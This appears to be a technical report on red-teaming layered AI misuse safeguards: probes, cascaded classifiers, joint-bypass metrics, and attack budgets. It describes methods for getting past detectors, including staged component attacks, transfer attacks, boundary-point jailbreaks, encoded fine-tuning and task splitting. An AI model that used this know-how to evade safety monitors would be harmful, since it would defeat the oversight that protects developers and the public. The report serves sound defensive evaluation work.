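| Final output only | Nothing distinct: a refusal could come from the model or from either detector | Nothing distinct, for the same reason |
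| Block signal | That the safeguards stopped the exchange, but not the probe's part in it | The same signal, but not the classifier's part in it |
| Blocking layer | Whether the probe raised an alarm | Whether the classifier ran and what it decided |
| Scores | A running score as the guarded model reads and writes | A score for the prompt and for each part of the answer |
| Separate queries | A score for any transcript, but only by running it through the guarded model | A score for any transcript, without the guarded model |
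| Weights | The probe's weights, which are useful only with the guarded model's activations | The classifier's weights and gradients |
| Fine-tuning (can accompany any other tier) | The signals of that tier, from a probe that reads a model the tester has altered | The signals of that tier, from a classifier the tester has not altered |

The blocking-layer tier applies most clearly to detectors that run in parallel with separate thresholds. In Anthropic's January 2026 system, the decision to block depends on both layers' scores together, so no single layer blocks anything. An attacker could learn at most whether the probe escalated.

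### Why a probe is harder to reach

An attacker who wants to beat a text classifier can practise on a similar one. Several developers have released guard models with open weights, and OpenAI offers a moderation classifier as a standalone service. Practising on the actual probe requires access to the guarded model with the probe attached, but an attacker could instead train a probe on an open-weight model. Experiments would be needed to show whether attacks on this substitute also work against a commercial model's probe. STACK did not test this because its pipeline had no probe.

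This protection depends on keeping the guarded model's weights private. Blandfort and Graham cite earlier white-box studies in which attackers reliably hid unsafe states from probes. Keeping the weights private also hampers independent research, because an outside laboratory needs the company's cooperation to examine a commercial probe, unlike a public text classifier. Blandfort and Graham trained their own probes on open-weight models, following a published recipe.

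The developer can test its probe more directly. It can run a finished transcript through the guarded model and score the resulting activations, even if the model would have refused to write that text. This shows what the probe misses, though some of those misses won't help an attacker who can't get the model to write the text. Some services give users a little of this access by letting them write the start of the model's answer. McKenzie and colleagues assumed that their attacker could not do this, because a developer can easily disable the feature.

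### What STACK found

McKenzie and colleagues built an open-source pipeline inspired by Anthropic's first-generation classifiers. The guarded model was Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. An input classifier $f_q$ scored the user's query $q$, and an output classifier $f_r$ scored the finished response $m(q)$. The pipeline returned the response only if both scores were below their thresholds:

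$$f_q(q) < t_q \quad \text{and} \quad f_r(m(q)) < t_r$$

The best classifiers the team found were copies of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, prompted with a few examples and used without further training. They outperformed ShieldGemma, a specialised guard model with the same base.

The pipeline had no exchange classifier, which would see both the query and the response. McKenzie and colleagues reasoned that wording that fools the input classifier might also fool any other classifier that sees the query. Anthropic's red-teaming had suggested otherwise, which is why the company adopted exchange classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues expect real pipelines to include one.

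STACK set the thresholds so that each pipeline refused 15% of harmless queries. It calls this rate impractically high, so the test favours the defender. Cunningham and colleagues used a rate of 0.1%, but the two rates are not directly comparable. Some of STACK's harmless queries came from a collection that models often refuse by mistake, while theirs came from WildChat, which consists of ordinary conversations.

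The main test used ClearHarm, a set of weapons-related requests with no plausible innocent purpose. An attack succeeded on a request if at least one of 40 attempts produced a response that a GPT-4o grader gave top marks for both specificity and convincingness. The baseline attack, which rephrases requests persuasively and ignores the classifiers, succeeded on 0% of requests. An adaptive attack that targeted the separate components succeeded on 71%, the best result among four finished attacks. The attacker saw only accept-or-reject decisions but could tell which stage had blocked a query.

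In the transfer version, the team developed the attack on a substitute pipeline built from a different model family, then tried it on the target, where it succeeded on 33% of requests. This attacker was supposed to know nothing about the target's individual components. To save time, however, the researchers chose which attacks to transfer by checking them against those components, which an outsider could not have done. They argue that an attacker could instead test candidates on the whole pipeline, but they did not try this. They also expect the transfer attack to fail against classifiers that read the answer while the model is writing it, as Anthropic's do. The 33% is evidence that transfer can work, but it is a poor estimate of how often it would work for an outsider.

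The transfer attack had access to scores from its substitute and used about a thirtieth of the compute, so the gap between 71% and 33% does not isolate the value of knowing which stage blocked a query.

McKenzie and colleagues also found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking components separately. At the time, the Opus 4 API disclosed which component had blocked a query. For GPT-5, an attacker could infer this from side channels over successive queries. Both commercial systems therefore leaked the information that the laboratory test assumed an attacker would have.

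### Hiding which layer blocked

The team recommends making refusals look alike whether a classifier or the model refused. For example, when a classifier blocks an exchange, the developer can have the guarded model write the refusal. The team also recommends running a query through every stage even after an early stage has flagged it, so that a quick refusal does not reveal that the early stage flagged it.

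To defend against transfer attacks, the team advises developers not to expose their safeguards, or closely related ones, through open-weight releases or moderation services. They also suggest training safeguards on proprietary data or building them from a base model that outsiders can't obtain, so that an attacker's substitute resembles the target less. These recommendations follow from how the attack works, and the team did not measure how much each would lower the success rate.

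Applying the timing advice to a cascade takes a lot of compute. If Anthropic ran its exchange classifier on all traffic instead of the 5.5% that the probe escalates, response time could not reveal an escalation, but the safeguard would use about 18 times as much compute (1/0.055). Releasing all answers at a slightly slower, steady pace might hide the check with less compute.

OpenAI's design may leak similar information. If NeuralTrust's account of GPT-5.6 is right, a user who notices an answer pause learns that the probe raised an alarm, even if the separate check then clears the answer. With Fable 5, Anthropic switches to Claude Opus 4.8 when a classifier blocks a response, so users can detect the block if the interface shows which model answered.

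Uniform refusals also hinder honest users. A security researcher who knows that a classifier blocked a request can report a false alarm or switch to another tool, but after a uniform refusal the researcher can't tell whether the wording, the topic or the model was the problem.

### Fine-tuning access

An attacker with fine-tuning access can change the model the detectors monitor. *Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can supply training examples and reward signals through a commercial interface but can't control the finer training settings. The developer's text classifiers screen both the training data and later conversations.

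A text classifier has difficulty judging encoded content that it can't decode. Sel and colleagues tested whether a probe would do better. They trained probes on unencoded biology-related and general text and tested them on encoded text. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance.

The probes were no help in models that could not decode the text, where the AUC was between 0.27 and 0.46. In models that had learned to decode it, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 across all the model sizes and both probe types tested. This is probably because a model that can decode a message represents its meaning internally, where a probe can detect it whatever the text looks like. The same encoded message would therefore set off the probe only in a model that can make use of it.

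This is a good reason to pair a probe with a text classifier wherever a developer offers fine-tuning. None of the several ways the team tried to train a model to evade the probe meaningfully reduced detection. But AUC does not depend on a threshold, so the result doesn't show how much harmful content a probe would catch while refusing only 0.1% of ordinary traffic. The harmful and harmless examples came from two published sets of test questions, which may be easier to tell apart than real conversations. Sel and colleagues regard false alarms, new encodings and resistance to attack as open problems.

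### Accounts and bans

Access also depends on what happens to an account after its owner triggers alarms. OpenAI states that biological misuse can lead to suspension and, in egregious cases, a report to law enforcement. A tester whose account is exempt from such measures has an advantage over ordinary users.

An exemption from account bans is easy to overlook in a test that otherwise looks realistic. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who learns only whether each query was flagged. Their automated attack succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier. A customer might get the same feedback, but the team used accounts that were not subject to bans. They note that repeated flags on a standard account would probably have led to a ban.

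Account bans limit how many flagged attempts an attacker can make from each account. If a developer bans an account after $k$ flags, an attacker who triggers $N$ flags while developing an attack needs about $N/k$ accounts. For example, if the attack took 10,000 flags and the developer banned accounts after 20, the attacker would need 500 accounts and would have to keep the developer from connecting them.

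Flagging a user can also change the safeguard. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse more kinds of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A real attacker who sets off many alarms might therefore face a stricter model than a tester whose account keeps its ordinary status.

### Full knowledge or a realistic outsider

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge and access a test should give the attacker. Nasr and colleagues follow the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They assume the attacker knows the design, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence and not the attacker's ignorance. They also urge companies to give human red-teamers details of every defence in the system.

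Companies have given government testers more access than this. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the architecture of its safeguards, known vulnerabilities and detailed content rules. The testers could also see classifier scores and use versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded. Anthropic found that this access helped them focus on promising targets. After they developed one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards, because patching that technique alone would have left the underlying weakness in place.

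OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar terms for UK AISI's work on biological safeguards. The institute received prototypes, internal policy guidance, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off selected safeguards so testers could examine others in isolation. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

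OpenAI adds that real attackers would have neither these resources nor accounts with bans disabled, and that some of the failures would be much harder for them to find. This is the main argument for testing against a realistic outside attacker, since a developer with limited time should first fix the failures that attackers are likely to find. Davies and colleagues similarly note that their own attack took months of research and development, while Constitutional Classifiers are designed to resist less skilled people with less time and perhaps fewer queries.

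Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks includes discoverability as one of four measures. A technique gets the full score if it is already public, and 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The other three measures are the capability an attacker gains, the range of tasks the technique works on, and how easy it is to turn into a working attack. A technique that is hard to discover can therefore still receive a serious rating.

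The weakness of the outsider's view is that once a specialist finds a technique, others can copy it, so a discoverability score can go from 0 to full on the day someone publishes. Skill also varies greatly among outsiders. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for its cascade of two text classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

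Kerckhoffs's principle supports telling testers the detector's design and the policy, which are hard to keep secret anyway, but it doesn't require giving them weights or live scores. A cipher's design can be public because its security rests on a secret key that users can replace, and the nearest equivalents in a detector are its weights and thresholds. Sharing weights and live scores can still be worthwhile because it helps testers find faults sooner. A detector's weights are also harder to replace than a key, as the two weeks that Anthropic spent on its new cyber classifier in June 2026 suggest.

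The two kinds of test support different conclusions. Let $s$ be the highest success rate that anyone with a given level of knowledge and access could achieve. An insider can do everything an outsider can, so with equal skill and effort

$$s_{\text{outsider}} \le s_{\text{insider}}$$

A test shows only what particular people managed, which puts a lower bound on $s$ for their level of access.

| Tester | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
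|---|---|---|
| Insider with full knowledge | The safeguard has a fault, which outsiders may or may not be able to find | Good evidence, though not proof, that outsiders of similar skill and effort would fail too |
| Realistic outsider | Real attackers with the same access can succeed, and so can insiders | Evidence about similar outsiders, but little about anyone with more knowledge or access |

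The comparison assumes that both testers face the same safeguards. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the testers worked with OpenAI's biological content filters disabled to measure what the model itself could do, so their results are not evidence about the filters. OpenAI has given other outside testers models both with and without safeguards, which makes it possible to measure the difference the safeguards make.

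A test on an account exempt from bans belongs in the insider row on this point, even if the tester receives little feedback. OpenAI reports that, towards the end of UK AISI's work, universal attacks on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many flags during development. It concludes that monitoring would probably catch a malicious user who tried the same thing and eventually lead to a ban. That is a reasonable inference, but UK AISI could not test it because bans were disabled. A direct test would require developing the attack on ordinary accounts. Applying the real ban rules to the recorded flags would be easier, and would at least show when each account would have been banned.

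## What counts as getting past every layer

A joint bypass is a single exchange in which the attacker gets the harmful content they sought and the combined safeguards fail to stop it. The attack fails if the model refuses, a detector stops the answer, or the answer is no use to the attacker.

Let $q$ be the request the attacker wants answered and $y$ the response to whatever prompt the attacker actually sends. Let $B_t$ be 1 if the combined safeguards block the exchange at step $t$, and 0 if they don't. Step 0 is the check on the prompt, and steps 1 to $T$ cover the response as the model writes it. The exchange is a joint bypass if the following product equals 1:

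$$S = C(y) \times U(q, y) \times \prod_{t=0}^{T} (1 - B_t)$$

$C(y)$ is 1 if the model complies, and $U(q,y)$ is 1 if the answer is useful for the original request. A block at any step makes the product 0.

A useful answer implies that the model complied, so $C$ never changes the verdict. It is still worth recording because it separates attacks that the model refused from attacks that it complied with but that made its answer useless. *Breaking the Code* (2025) similarly reports four shares for coding agents: requests the agent complied with, those that also produced harmful code, those whose harmful code also parses, and those whose code also runs. Each is a share of all requests, so a reader can see where the attacks fail.

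Usefulness has to be judged against $q$ because attackers disguise their requests, and a disguised request may ask for something easier or less dangerous. McKenzie and colleagues always judge the answer against the undisguised request. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) likewise does not count harmful content as a success if it differs too much from what the attacker asked for.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, use much the same condition for a model with an input filter and an output filter. But their tables mostly report a "pass rate", the share of prompts that neither filter detects, whether or not the answer was harmful. With OpenAI's moderation service as both filters, one attack on GPT-4o had a pass rate of 26%. The same attack succeeded on only 5% of requests when there were no filters at all, so most of those passes were attacks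 that had already failed against the model. (Some other pass rates in the tables are higher than the detection rates beside them allow, so small differences mean little.)

An attack that gets no response has also failed. When Kramár and colleagues used an automated search to improve their test attacks, their scoring initially counted a missing response as a success, so the search sometimes produced prompts long enough to crash the servers. They changed the scoring to count a missing response as a failure.

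$B_t$ should describe what the deployed service does, which may differ from what its detectors compute. If a classifier times out and the service sends the answer anyway, $B_t$ is 0 whatever the classifier would have decided. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks, so they recommend testing the service end to end.

### The decision rule

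$B_t$ depends on how the developer combines the detectors. In the rules below, $p$ is the probe's score at step $t$, $c$ is the text classifier's score, and the other letters are settings the developer chooses.

| System | Blocks if |
|---|---|
| Parallel | $p > a$ or $c > b$ |
| Cascade | $p > e$ and $c > b$ |
| Ensemble | $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)c > k$ |
| Cascade with an ensemble at the second stage | $p > e$ and $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)c > k$ |
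| Cascade with two probe thresholds | $p \ge h$, or $e < p < h$ and the second detector flags the exchange |

Anthropic's January 2026 system follows the fourth rule, with $\alpha = 0.55$. The Gemini cascade follows the fifth.

Suppose, with invented thresholds, that a system of Anthropic's kind escalates an exchange if the probe score exceeds −2 and refuses it if $0.55p + 0.45c$ exceeds 0. Three harmful exchanges have the following scores, written as (probe, classifier):

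- **(−3, 6).** The probe score is below −2, so the exchange passes without escalation. The classifier never runs, and the 6 is the score it would have given. The weighted sum would have been 1.05, well above the refusal threshold.
- **(−1, 2).** The exchange escalates. The weighted sum is −0.55 + 0.90 = 0.35, so the system refuses.
- **(1, −2).** The exchange escalates. The weighted sum is 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, so it passes, although the probe alone was suspicious.

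A parallel rule that blocks when either score exceeds 0 refuses all three.

| Rule | (−3, 6) | (−1, 2) | (1, −2) | Harmful exchanges passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, either score above 0 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | 0 of 3 |
| Ensemble on all traffic, weighted sum above 0 | Refuse | Refuse | Pass | 1 of 3 |
| Cascade with an ensemble at the second stage | Pass | Refuse | Pass | 2 of 3 |

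The detectors and their scores are the same in every row. With a threshold of 0, the probe alone catches one of the three exchanges and the classifier alone catches two. Multiplying the miss rates gives an expected joint miss rate of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, which matches none of the rows. The cascade lets through more than the classifier alone would, because the probe doesn't pass the first exchange to the classifier and doesn't change the classifier's result on the third.

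Joint bypass is therefore a property of the whole system, and testers can't compute it from per-layer catch rates. For a parallel system, those rates at least set limits. If the probe misses a share $m_p$ of attacks and the classifier misses $m_c$, the share that both miss lies between

$$\max(0,\; m_p + m_c - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(m_p,\; m_c)$$

and its position in that range depends on how far the misses overlap. Even these limits don't apply to the cascade with an ensemble, which has no separate refusal threshold for either detector. A tester who quotes "the probe's catch rate" for such a system has had to invent a threshold that the system never uses.

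The parallel rule does best on these three exchanges because it blocks most readily, but it would also refuse more harmless traffic than any other rule. Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every jailbreak technique they tried can be detected by at least one of their six filters. A developer who ran all six in parallel would get that protection, but one of them, PromptGuard, flagged every harmless prompt in their test.

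Combining sound parts can fail more severely in image classification. Some image classifiers issue certificates, which guarantee that no sufficiently small change to a given image will alter the verdict. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows that a cascade of such classifiers can issue false certificates. In the worst case, a cascade was accurate and certified as robust on 97% of test images, but its accuracy under attack was 11%. Language-model detectors have no such certificates, so developers have even less reason to infer the strength of a cascade from the strength of its parts.

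When an answer is streamed, the two scores can peak at different moments. Suppose the scores are (3, −5) early in an answer and (−1, 1) later. The weighted sums are −0.60 and −0.10, so the example system never blocks. A tester who saved only each detector's highest score would combine 3 with 1, get 2.10, and wrongly record a refusal. To avoid this error, testers have to log both scores at each step.

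### Testing one layer at a time

Testers can study each layer separately, looking for exchanges that get past the probe, then for ones that get past the classifier, and so on, or they can score every attempt on all the conditions together. Each approach finds failures that the other misses.

Testing each layer separately is a good way to find a weak layer behind a strong one. Suppose an attempt has independent 5% chances of getting a useful answer from the model, getting past the probe and getting past the classifier. The chance of all three together is 1 in 8,000, so 1,000 attempts scored jointly would have a 12% chance of producing at least one success. Testing each condition separately with 1,000 attempts would give about 50 successes each, enough to see what kinds of exchange each layer misses. McKenzie and colleagues point out that when the input classifier refuses a query, testers also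 can't see how the model and the output classifier would have handled it.

Testing each layer separately can't establish whether one exchange can exploit all the weaknesses at once. A change that gets past one layer may trigger another. It may also make the answer less accurate, as Cunningham and colleagues showed with two attacks that scatter a request in pieces and disguise the output. Claude Opus 4 normally answers 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but it scored 32.3% under the first attack, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 49% under the second. An attacker using the first method might evade the detectors and still get bad advice. The gap between the two scores suggests that other attacks could reduce scores less, so the team did not treat the loss of accuracy as a defence.

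Xin and colleagues report a similar trade-off, in which some of the attacks that evade filters best are less effective overall. This trade-off doesn't necessarily protect the system. McKenzie and colleagues' staged attack worked less well than a simple rephrasing attack on the unguarded model but was far more successful against the full pipeline.

Separate tests can also miss failures. In the example above, the attack (1, −2) passes the combined system, but a tester who tried it on the probe alone, with a threshold of 0, would record a catch and might discard it. An exchange that does moderately well on every condition can get past the combined system without being the best attack on any single layer. Joint scoring finds such exchanges because it keeps every exchange that passes the system's actual rule.

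A sensible evaluation tests each layer separately to find weaknesses, but takes its headline result only from scoring attacks against all the layers together. Testers shouldn't exempt the probe by assuming attackers can't reach it, since white-box research has shown that attackers can evade activation probes.

### What to log

For each attempt, the log should record whether the model complied, whether the answer was useful, which layer raised an alarm, and each layer's margin, meaning the distance between its score and its threshold. Recording only success or failure discards most of what a tester could learn from the attempt.

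In the example, the exchanges (−3, 6) and (1, −2) both pass. The first missed escalation by 1 point, and the developer could catch it by lowering the escalation threshold below −3, which would send more traffic to the classifier. The second was escalated but scored 0.35 below the refusal threshold, so sending more traffic to the classifier wouldn't help. The developer would have to change the weights, retrain a detector or lower the refusal threshold, which would also mean refusing more harmless requests.

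Margins are useful for failed attempts as well. A hundred failed attempts that all score far above the threshold are better evidence for a safeguard than a hundred that barely exceed it. But scores from different detectors aren't on a common scale, so a margin of 1 on the probe may represent a very different amount of safety from a margin of 1 on the classifier.

Testers should also repeat the evaluation with each layer switched off. "Switching off the probe" is ambiguous in a cascade, because the probe determines what reaches the classifier. If nothing escalates, removing the probe disables both detectors. If everything escalates, the classifier checks all traffic, which uses much more compute than the full system. In the example, it would refuse (−3, 6) and (−1, 2), one more than the full system refuses. With the classifier switched off and a probe threshold of 0, the system would refuse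 only (1, −2).

These single-layer thresholds are arbitrary, so in a real test the developer would recalibrate each reduced system to the same refusal rate as the full one. Otherwise a layer could look valuable only because removing it made the system more permissive. Replacing the model with a version trained to comply instead of refuse shows how much of the protection comes from the detectors.

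Replaying saved exchanges through each reduced system is quick and shows which layer stopped a particular attack, but the saved attacks don't adapt to the system being tested. To learn how much harder a layer makes an attacker's work, testers need to develop new attacks against each reduced system.

Outside testers can log less, but they can still distinguish different kinds of failure. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal from its API. When a streaming classifier intervenes, the API returns a successful response with "refusal" as the stop reason. It returns an error code when input fails validation, and ordinary text when the model itself refuses. A tester who counts only errors will miss the classifier's refusals.

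This information is easily lost in Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a task that ends in a classifier refusal usually scores zero, which looks the same as the model failing the task. In a red-team test, a tester could mistake such a refusal for a poor answer caused by the attack. Inspect has a setting that reports refusals as errors instead.

### Partial answers

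If a classifier cuts off an answer halfway, the strict condition counts the attack as a failure because $B_t$ was 1 at some step, even though the attacker may already have the part of the answer they needed. Cunningham and colleagues' results on stored exchanges have this weakness.

How much of a refused answer the attacker keeps depends on the interface. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal can arrive before any output or partway through it, and tells developers to discard a partial answer. With streaming, an attacker can ignore that advice and keep the text already sent. When a request without streaming goes to a fallback model after a mid-answer refusal, the response omits the partial text. The same attack could therefore yield useful partial text with streaming but not through this kind of request.

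*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a tradeoff for systems that check only finished answers. They can show the text immediately and leak harmful content before withdrawing it, or hold the text back and delay every answer. Checking during generation reduces the leakage but does not always eliminate it.

A measure from work on video generators fits this case well. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) defines exposure as the number of harmful frames a viewer has seen before the guard acts. For text, if $\nu$ is the step where harmful content begins, $\tau$ is the step where the system blocks, and $h_t$ is the amount of harmful content released at step $t$, then

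$$E = \sum_{t=\nu}^{\tau-1} h_t$$

Exposure is 0 if the block comes at or before the first harmful step, and covers all the harmful content if no block comes. The video study pairs exposure with the chance of interrupting a harmless stream.

*SentGuard* (2026) reports a simpler measure, the share of the response's tokens that the model produces before the guard first judges it unsafe. This is a good measure of saved computation but a poor measure of harm, because the first 30% of an answer may be a polite introduction or may contain the one fact the attacker lacked. Testers should give the text delivered before the block to the same grader that judges complete answers. If it is useful enough to pass, the test should count the exchange as a bypass and note that the block came too late.

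### Harm spread over several exchanges

An attacker may also split a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines such an attack as a sequence of requests that together accomplish a harmful goal, although no single request does. Each exchange fails the usefulness condition when scored separately, because no single answer is enough for $q$. A test that scores only single exchanges would therefore record no bypasses even though the attacker got everything needed for $q$.

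The remedy is to apply $U$ to whatever the attacker can assemble from all the delivered answers. The no-block condition also needs adjusting, because an attacker who is refused once still has the earlier answers and may be able to finish without the refused piece.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well splitting questions into parts works on 50 hard biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and weaker, unguarded models usually get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly and at most 18.7% under ordinary jailbreaks. When a weak model split each question and combined GPT-5's replies, the rate rose to 45.3%, and training the weak model to split questions better raised it to 50.6%. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, splitting did no better than the best ordinary jailbreak. The questions were multiple-choice, so some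 of the right answers were guesses.

Since the attacker's own model does part of the work, Brown and colleagues subtract what it could achieve without help:

$$\Delta = r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}}$$

Here $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of harmful tasks completed with the guarded model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the weak model completes alone. Without subtracting $r_{\text{weak}}$, evaluators could attribute successes to the guarded model that the attacker could have achieved with the weak model alone.

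A probe or exchange classifier that sees only one conversation at a time cannot connect pieces sent in separate conversations. Brown and colleagues propose detectors that keep a record of each user's earlier queries. An evaluation of the whole system should include any such batch-level monitoring that can act before the attacker has finished.

Pramod and colleagues make that timing explicit for AI agents. At message 25 of one transcript, an agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it mails the stolen passwords to the attacker. A flag at message 25 earns the monitor credit, but a flag at message 71 earns none because the passwords are gone. The team's monitors read text, not activations. Some distinguished harmful transcripts from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.95 on divided tasks, but all of them were poor at raising their first flag at the right time.

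The team also gives no credit for a flag raised before the agent has committed to anything harmful, since a monitor that flags so early would disrupt legitimate work. This rule is too strict for counting bypasses, because a block at message 1 stops the attack even if the flag was unjustified. Testers can count the block and then run harmless conversations with the same opening to see whether the detector stops those too.

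### Fallback to a weaker model

When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, another model may answer it instead. The attacker may then get harmful help from the service without getting past Fable 5's safeguards. If the fallback model's answer is useful for $q$, the tester should record both a harmful answer from the service and a successful block on Fable 5.

How much such an answer matters depends on what the attacker could have got by asking the fallback model directly. Brown and colleagues' subtraction works here too, with the fallback model in place of the weak one. If users can already choose that model and it gives the same answer, the fallback has added nothing to what the attacker can do.

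A block in the middle of a streamed answer is harder to classify. According to Anthropic's documentation, the fallback model then continues from the text the first model already wrote. The finished answer mixes text from two models, and its most useful part may come from the stronger one. Testers should grade the whole answer and, separately, the text written before the handoff.

For about an hour after a fallback, the service can also send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model, without running the first, if those requests allow fallback. A red-teamer might spend the rest of a session attacking Claude Opus 4.8 while believing that the target was Fable 5. These later responses contain no handoff marker, because no model declined that turn, but they name the model that answered. Inspect therefore records both the requested model and the serving model. Testers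 who want to study one model's safeguards can leave fallback off.

### Flags that lead only to a review

Some alarms only flag an exchange for a person or another system to review later, and the service still delivers the answer. $B_t$ is 0 throughout, so if the answer is useful, the exchange is a joint bypass. Counting the flag as a block would credit the safeguards with preventing harm that had already happened.

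The flag can still limit what the attacker gets afterward. If an attacker needs ten answers and collects two a day, a review that suspends the account at the end of the third day leaves the attacker with six, and the tester should judge whether those six are enough. If the attacker had collected all ten on the first afternoon, the same review would have prevented nothing. The log should therefore record both when the flag was raised and when the service acted. If suspensions are disabled for the test, the tester has to estimate when the service would have acted from the developer's usual review times.

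## Query, compute, time and money budgets

The number of joint bypasses a test finds depends partly on the testers' effort. That effort takes queries, compute, time and money, and an attacker can run out of one while having plenty of the others.

| Currency | What it counts | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Requests sent to the live system | Rate limits and the price of each request |
| Flagged queries | Requests that set off a detector | The developer's rules on bans |
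| Accounts | Separate identities the attacker uses | Identity checks and the developer's ability to link accounts |
| Computation | Work on the attacker's own hardware, often in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) | The hardware the attacker can buy or rent |
| Expert hours | Time that skilled people spend on this target | The supply of skilled people |
| Money | Whatever the attacker pays for | The attacker's funds |
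| Research time | Time spent inventing and building the method | Skill, and whether a working tool is already available |

Attackers can often substitute one resource for another. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled attacks from known jailbreak techniques. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations worked reliably in at least one area of misuse, compared with 385 of 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The red-teamer's knowledge cut the number of candidates per working attack from about 16 to 1.3, so an evaluator who counted only queries would get two very different measures of the same safeguard.

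METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that comparing an AI agent's spending with a human's requires a common unit such as dollars. Dollars work for API charges and rented processors, which have market prices, but it is much harder to price a new research idea or the risk of being reported to the police.

### The boundary-point study

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its boundary-point study in February 2026. In it, Davies and colleagues report that developing the attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against GPT-5's input classifier.

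The dollar figure also depends on which guarded model the attacker queries, even when the classifiers are equally hard to beat. The team attacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5 because the same classifier system guarded both and Sonnet was faster and cheaper.

Both attacks worked on biology questions that the search had not used. Against Anthropic's system, with some extra prompting, the answers that came through scored an average of 68% on the rubric. The automated search targeted only the classifiers, so the team used a jailbreak found by a person to get past the model's own refusals. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, AISI's summary of the study, such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers.

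The attack's largest resource requirement was probably the months of research behind the method. AISI reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with its help. The published paper leaves out important details, and experienced engineers who tried to work from it alone still had substantial research to do.

Let $F$ be the cost of developing a method, $n$ the number of attacks that share it, and $m$ the running cost of each attack. Then

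$$\text{cost per attack} = \frac{F}{n} + m$$

If the research cost $200,000 (an invented figure) and each attack costs $330 to run, using the method once costs $200,330 in total. If attackers use it 100 times, the average falls to $2,330 per attack. The $330 alone is what an attack would cost someone who already had a working tool and accounts exempt from bans.

The team attacked Anthropic's classifiers as they stood on November 27, 2025. Anthropic began shadow deployment of its probe-and-classifier system four days later, so the team probably faced only text classifiers. Nobody has published a comparable query count for a system that includes a probe.

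### GPU-hours and expert hours

STACK's costs are for computation. McKenzie and colleagues used 507 GPU-hours on H100s, a type of data-centre processor, for the attack that succeeded on 71% of requests, and 15 for the transfer attack that succeeded on 33%. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the two attacks would cost about $1,000 and $30.

Those GPU-hours aren't directly comparable to the 660,000 queries. McKenzie and colleagues ran the target pipeline themselves, so the 507 hours presumably include the compute used to answer the attacker's queries. A commercial service answers queries on its own hardware, charges for each one, and can ban the attacker.

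UK AISI has often measured safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of its red team, reported that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, because companies had concentrated their protection on a few subjects. Times for the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

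In spring 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 and developed a universal jailbreak of its cyber safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version. A configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final one.

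The change from 7 hours in 2025 to 6 hours in 2026 does not show that safeguards stopped improving, because the tests may have covered different subjects and the institute's experts have gained experience and better tools. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of them using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts. With such a tool, experts can make far more attempts in six hours than they could by hand. It is also unclear whether "six hours" means elapsed time or total working time, since four people working for six hours put in 24 person-hours.

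### Repeated attempts

Two detectors that each miss 5% of attacks would jointly miss 0.25% if their misses were independent. An attacker who fails can try again. If every attempt has a 0.25% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0025)^{300} \approx 0.53$$

If the probe and the classifier both miss 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes about 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one past both. Even a safeguard that stops 99.75% of attempts is more likely than not to fail at least once over the same number of attempts.

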